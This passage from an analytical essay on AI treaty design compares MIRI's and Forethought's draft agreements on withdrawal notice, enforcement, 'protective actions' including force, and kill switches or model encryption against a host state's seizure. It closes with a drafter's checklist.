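Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties would need to be released from the limit in time to stay ahead. Finke recommends four months' notice because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had longer notice periods, with four months falling at the 28th percentile.

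The calculation assumes that the parties detect the project on its first day. If they detect it after two months and the outsider needs four months to build, a party that immediately gives four months' notice will still be bound for two months after the outsider starts training. To avoid this, the notice period would have to be no longer than the construction time minus the detection delay, or two months in this example.

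Finke has in mind a treaty limit at about the scale of a single frontier data centre. Under the lower ceiling in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider would need only about 130 H100s for a 90-day run and could put them in an existing building, so the drafter could learn very little from construction time.

The parties that stay have the opposite interest, because they need time to respond to the one that leaves. A departing state may already have a suitable data centre. If it has a gigawatt site and half the power reaches the chips, it could run about 700,000 H100s and complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 days. The other parties would have roughly four and a half months between the withdrawal notice and the finished model. They could prepare their own training runs in that time, but could not build many new data centres.

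No single notice period suits both purposes. A separate clause could let the parties raise the limit for everyone once they have confirmed that an outsider is about to pass it. Parties could then keep up without withdrawing, so the notice period for withdrawal could be longer.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, strongly favours the parties that stay. During the 12-month notice period, a departing state must either move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. If China left, the United States might be the only remaining Council member, in which case China would have to surrender its chips on terms set by its main rival. A government that thought its supreme interests were in danger would be unlikely to comply.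 It might instead remain a party and stop cooperating, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

### Leaving out the right to withdraw

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty and the controversy over withdrawals from the other two treaties.

The Washington Naval Treaty bound all five powers for a minimum period and then allowed withdrawal, which Japan used at the first opportunity. The treaty is a good argument for barring withdrawal before a fixed date, but poor support for barring it permanently.

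Omitting a withdrawal clause would also leave it unclear whether a party could legally leave. Under Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. A government that wanted to leave could argue for years that one of these exceptions applied. Forethought's draft treaty has this problem because it has no withdrawal clause. It also does not specify what happens to a departing founder's data centres or investment.

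Finke is right that a lawful exit makes leaving easier, as the mild American response to Japan showed. But an exclusive-commitment clause needs an exit even if everyone capable of building the technology has joined, because another party might be cheating or the host state might have seized the framework.

### From consultation to sanctions

Under most treaties, the first response to a suspected breach is to ask the accused state for an explanation. MIRI's draft gives the state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. Even 36 hours may be too long for AI, since 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. If there is credible evidence of an unlicensed run, the accused state should have to pause it before it has to explain.

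If a state's answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. A two-member Council needs both votes for a majority, so it could not find the United States or China in breach unless the accused state agreed. The variant from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a 15-member council that decides by majority, so it could find a state in breach without that state's agreement. A finding may still achieve little by itself. Under the 1952 defence treaty, for example, a court could rule against a state but could not punish it.

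Sanctions work slowly. MIRI concedes in its draft that they did not persuade North Korea to give up its weapons. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects a ban on chip sales to become more effective over time, because chips wear out and become obsolete. Such a ban would help against a country trying to build an AI industry over several years, but not against one that already had enough chips for a forbidden run.

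Forethought's proposal relies on loss of access to punish breaches. Non-member countries that break the rules lose their share of the profits and the right to buy the project's AI services or trade in AI products. They also lose the members' promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Withdrawing that promise sounds like a threat, and might lead a frightened government to speed up its own programme.

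Under Forethought's treaty text, enforcement decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have at least 52%, so it could block any penalty against itself. A state accused of a breach should have no vote on the response.

### Force and "protective actions"

Article XII of MIRI's draft goes much further, letting any party take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Force is a last resort, and except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first.

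The article also requires the action to be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it must not annex territory or try to change the government. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or to retaliate against it.

MIRI argues that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that written limits may reduce abuse. The argument has some merit, since governments have attacked nuclear programmes without any such rules. But a nuclear-armed state whose data centre had been bombed would decide for itself whether the action was "measured". The attacker would also have acted on its own evidence before the Council reviewed it.

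That evidence could easily be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 100 suspicious buildings contains a secret project, and that intelligence agencies flag 95% of these but also 2% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged buildings would contain one. American agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons programs in 2002, after years of inspections.

The legal case for using force is weak as well. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft invokes self-defence and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting first. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack in the ordinary sense, and the danger might be years away.

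A treaty cannot make such actions lawful by declaring them so, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. Parties might consent in advance to some measures on their own territory, but a government could later dispute that consent, and non-members would not have given any.

MIRI cites precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that states are willing to take such action, but not that it was lawful or that it worked. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. An attack may delay a project but also make the next one harder to find. Iraq's later programme was secret, and Iran did not let inspectors into its Isfahan enrichment plant after the 2025 strikes.

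A failed attack on an illegal project could cause the whole agreement to collapse. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that states with their own hardware may join the race unless they are certain they can stop such a project. At a minimum, an independent panel should assess the evidence before any party uses force, and the treaty should require reversible measures first, such as cutting off a site's power.

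### Protecting the framework from its host

Forethought proposes kill switches for the data centres and encryption of the trained model as safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the switches. The founders would hold separate parts of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

Splitting the model would protect a stored copy well. The United States would need five other founders to open it, and a thief would have to steal from several governments. The protection is much weaker while the model is in use or in training, because the chips normally need the parameters in readable form. A host that seized a running data centre might be able to copy them. Forethought includes the measure only "if technically feasible". Encryption also would not stop engineers who know how to train the model from training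 it again.

The proposal does not specify whether one founder could use the kill switch alone. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance in any year of using it by mistake or as blackmail. With nine founders acting independently, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is about 17% a year. If two had to agree, the chance would fall to about 1.3%. But the host would then need to persuade or intimidate fewer of the others to prevent a justified shutdown.

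The switch's design matters just as much. If the chips stop only when they receive a signal, a host could keep them running by cutting the cable before seizing the site. If they need fresh permission every few days, cutting the cable would eventually stop them. MIRI's commentary describes a similar option, in which new chips would have hardware locks that need continuing approval from several parties. The host would still have the chips and might find a way around the lock, so the other parties could count only on a delay.

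MIRI also mentions mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters. These would deter withdrawal, but in a crisis each side might want to use its switch first. MIRI's other suggestion is to place important equipment in third countries. The equipment would be safer from both powers there, though not from the host country.

### A drafter's checklist

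For notice:

- Set a date before which no party may withdraw, instead of omitting the exit clause.
- Name the body that receives notices, and start the period on the date of receipt.
- Provide that a suspended notice lapses, and that a later one starts from zero.
- Base the period on how long the departing state would need to acquire the capability and how long the others would need to respond. Recalculate it as construction times change.
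- Keep inspections and limits in full force until the last day.

For custody of assets:

- Record who owns each asset, whose territory it is on and who can switch it off.
- Specify what a departing party may keep, what it must return and who verifies this.
- Limit the share of the capability on any one party's territory. If politics makes that impossible, use equipment that stops without regular approval from several parties.
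- Keep the protection of other parties' property in force during war and after withdrawal.

For the return of capability:

- Estimate how long each party would need to rebuild on its own, and preserve enough trained staff and records to keep that time short.
- If the framework ends for everyone, release its assets simultaneously and in agreed shares, so that the host does not simply keep whatever is on its soil.
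- If one party seizes the framework, suspend the prohibition for the others as soon as an independent panel confirms the seizure. Give the panel a deadline in days.
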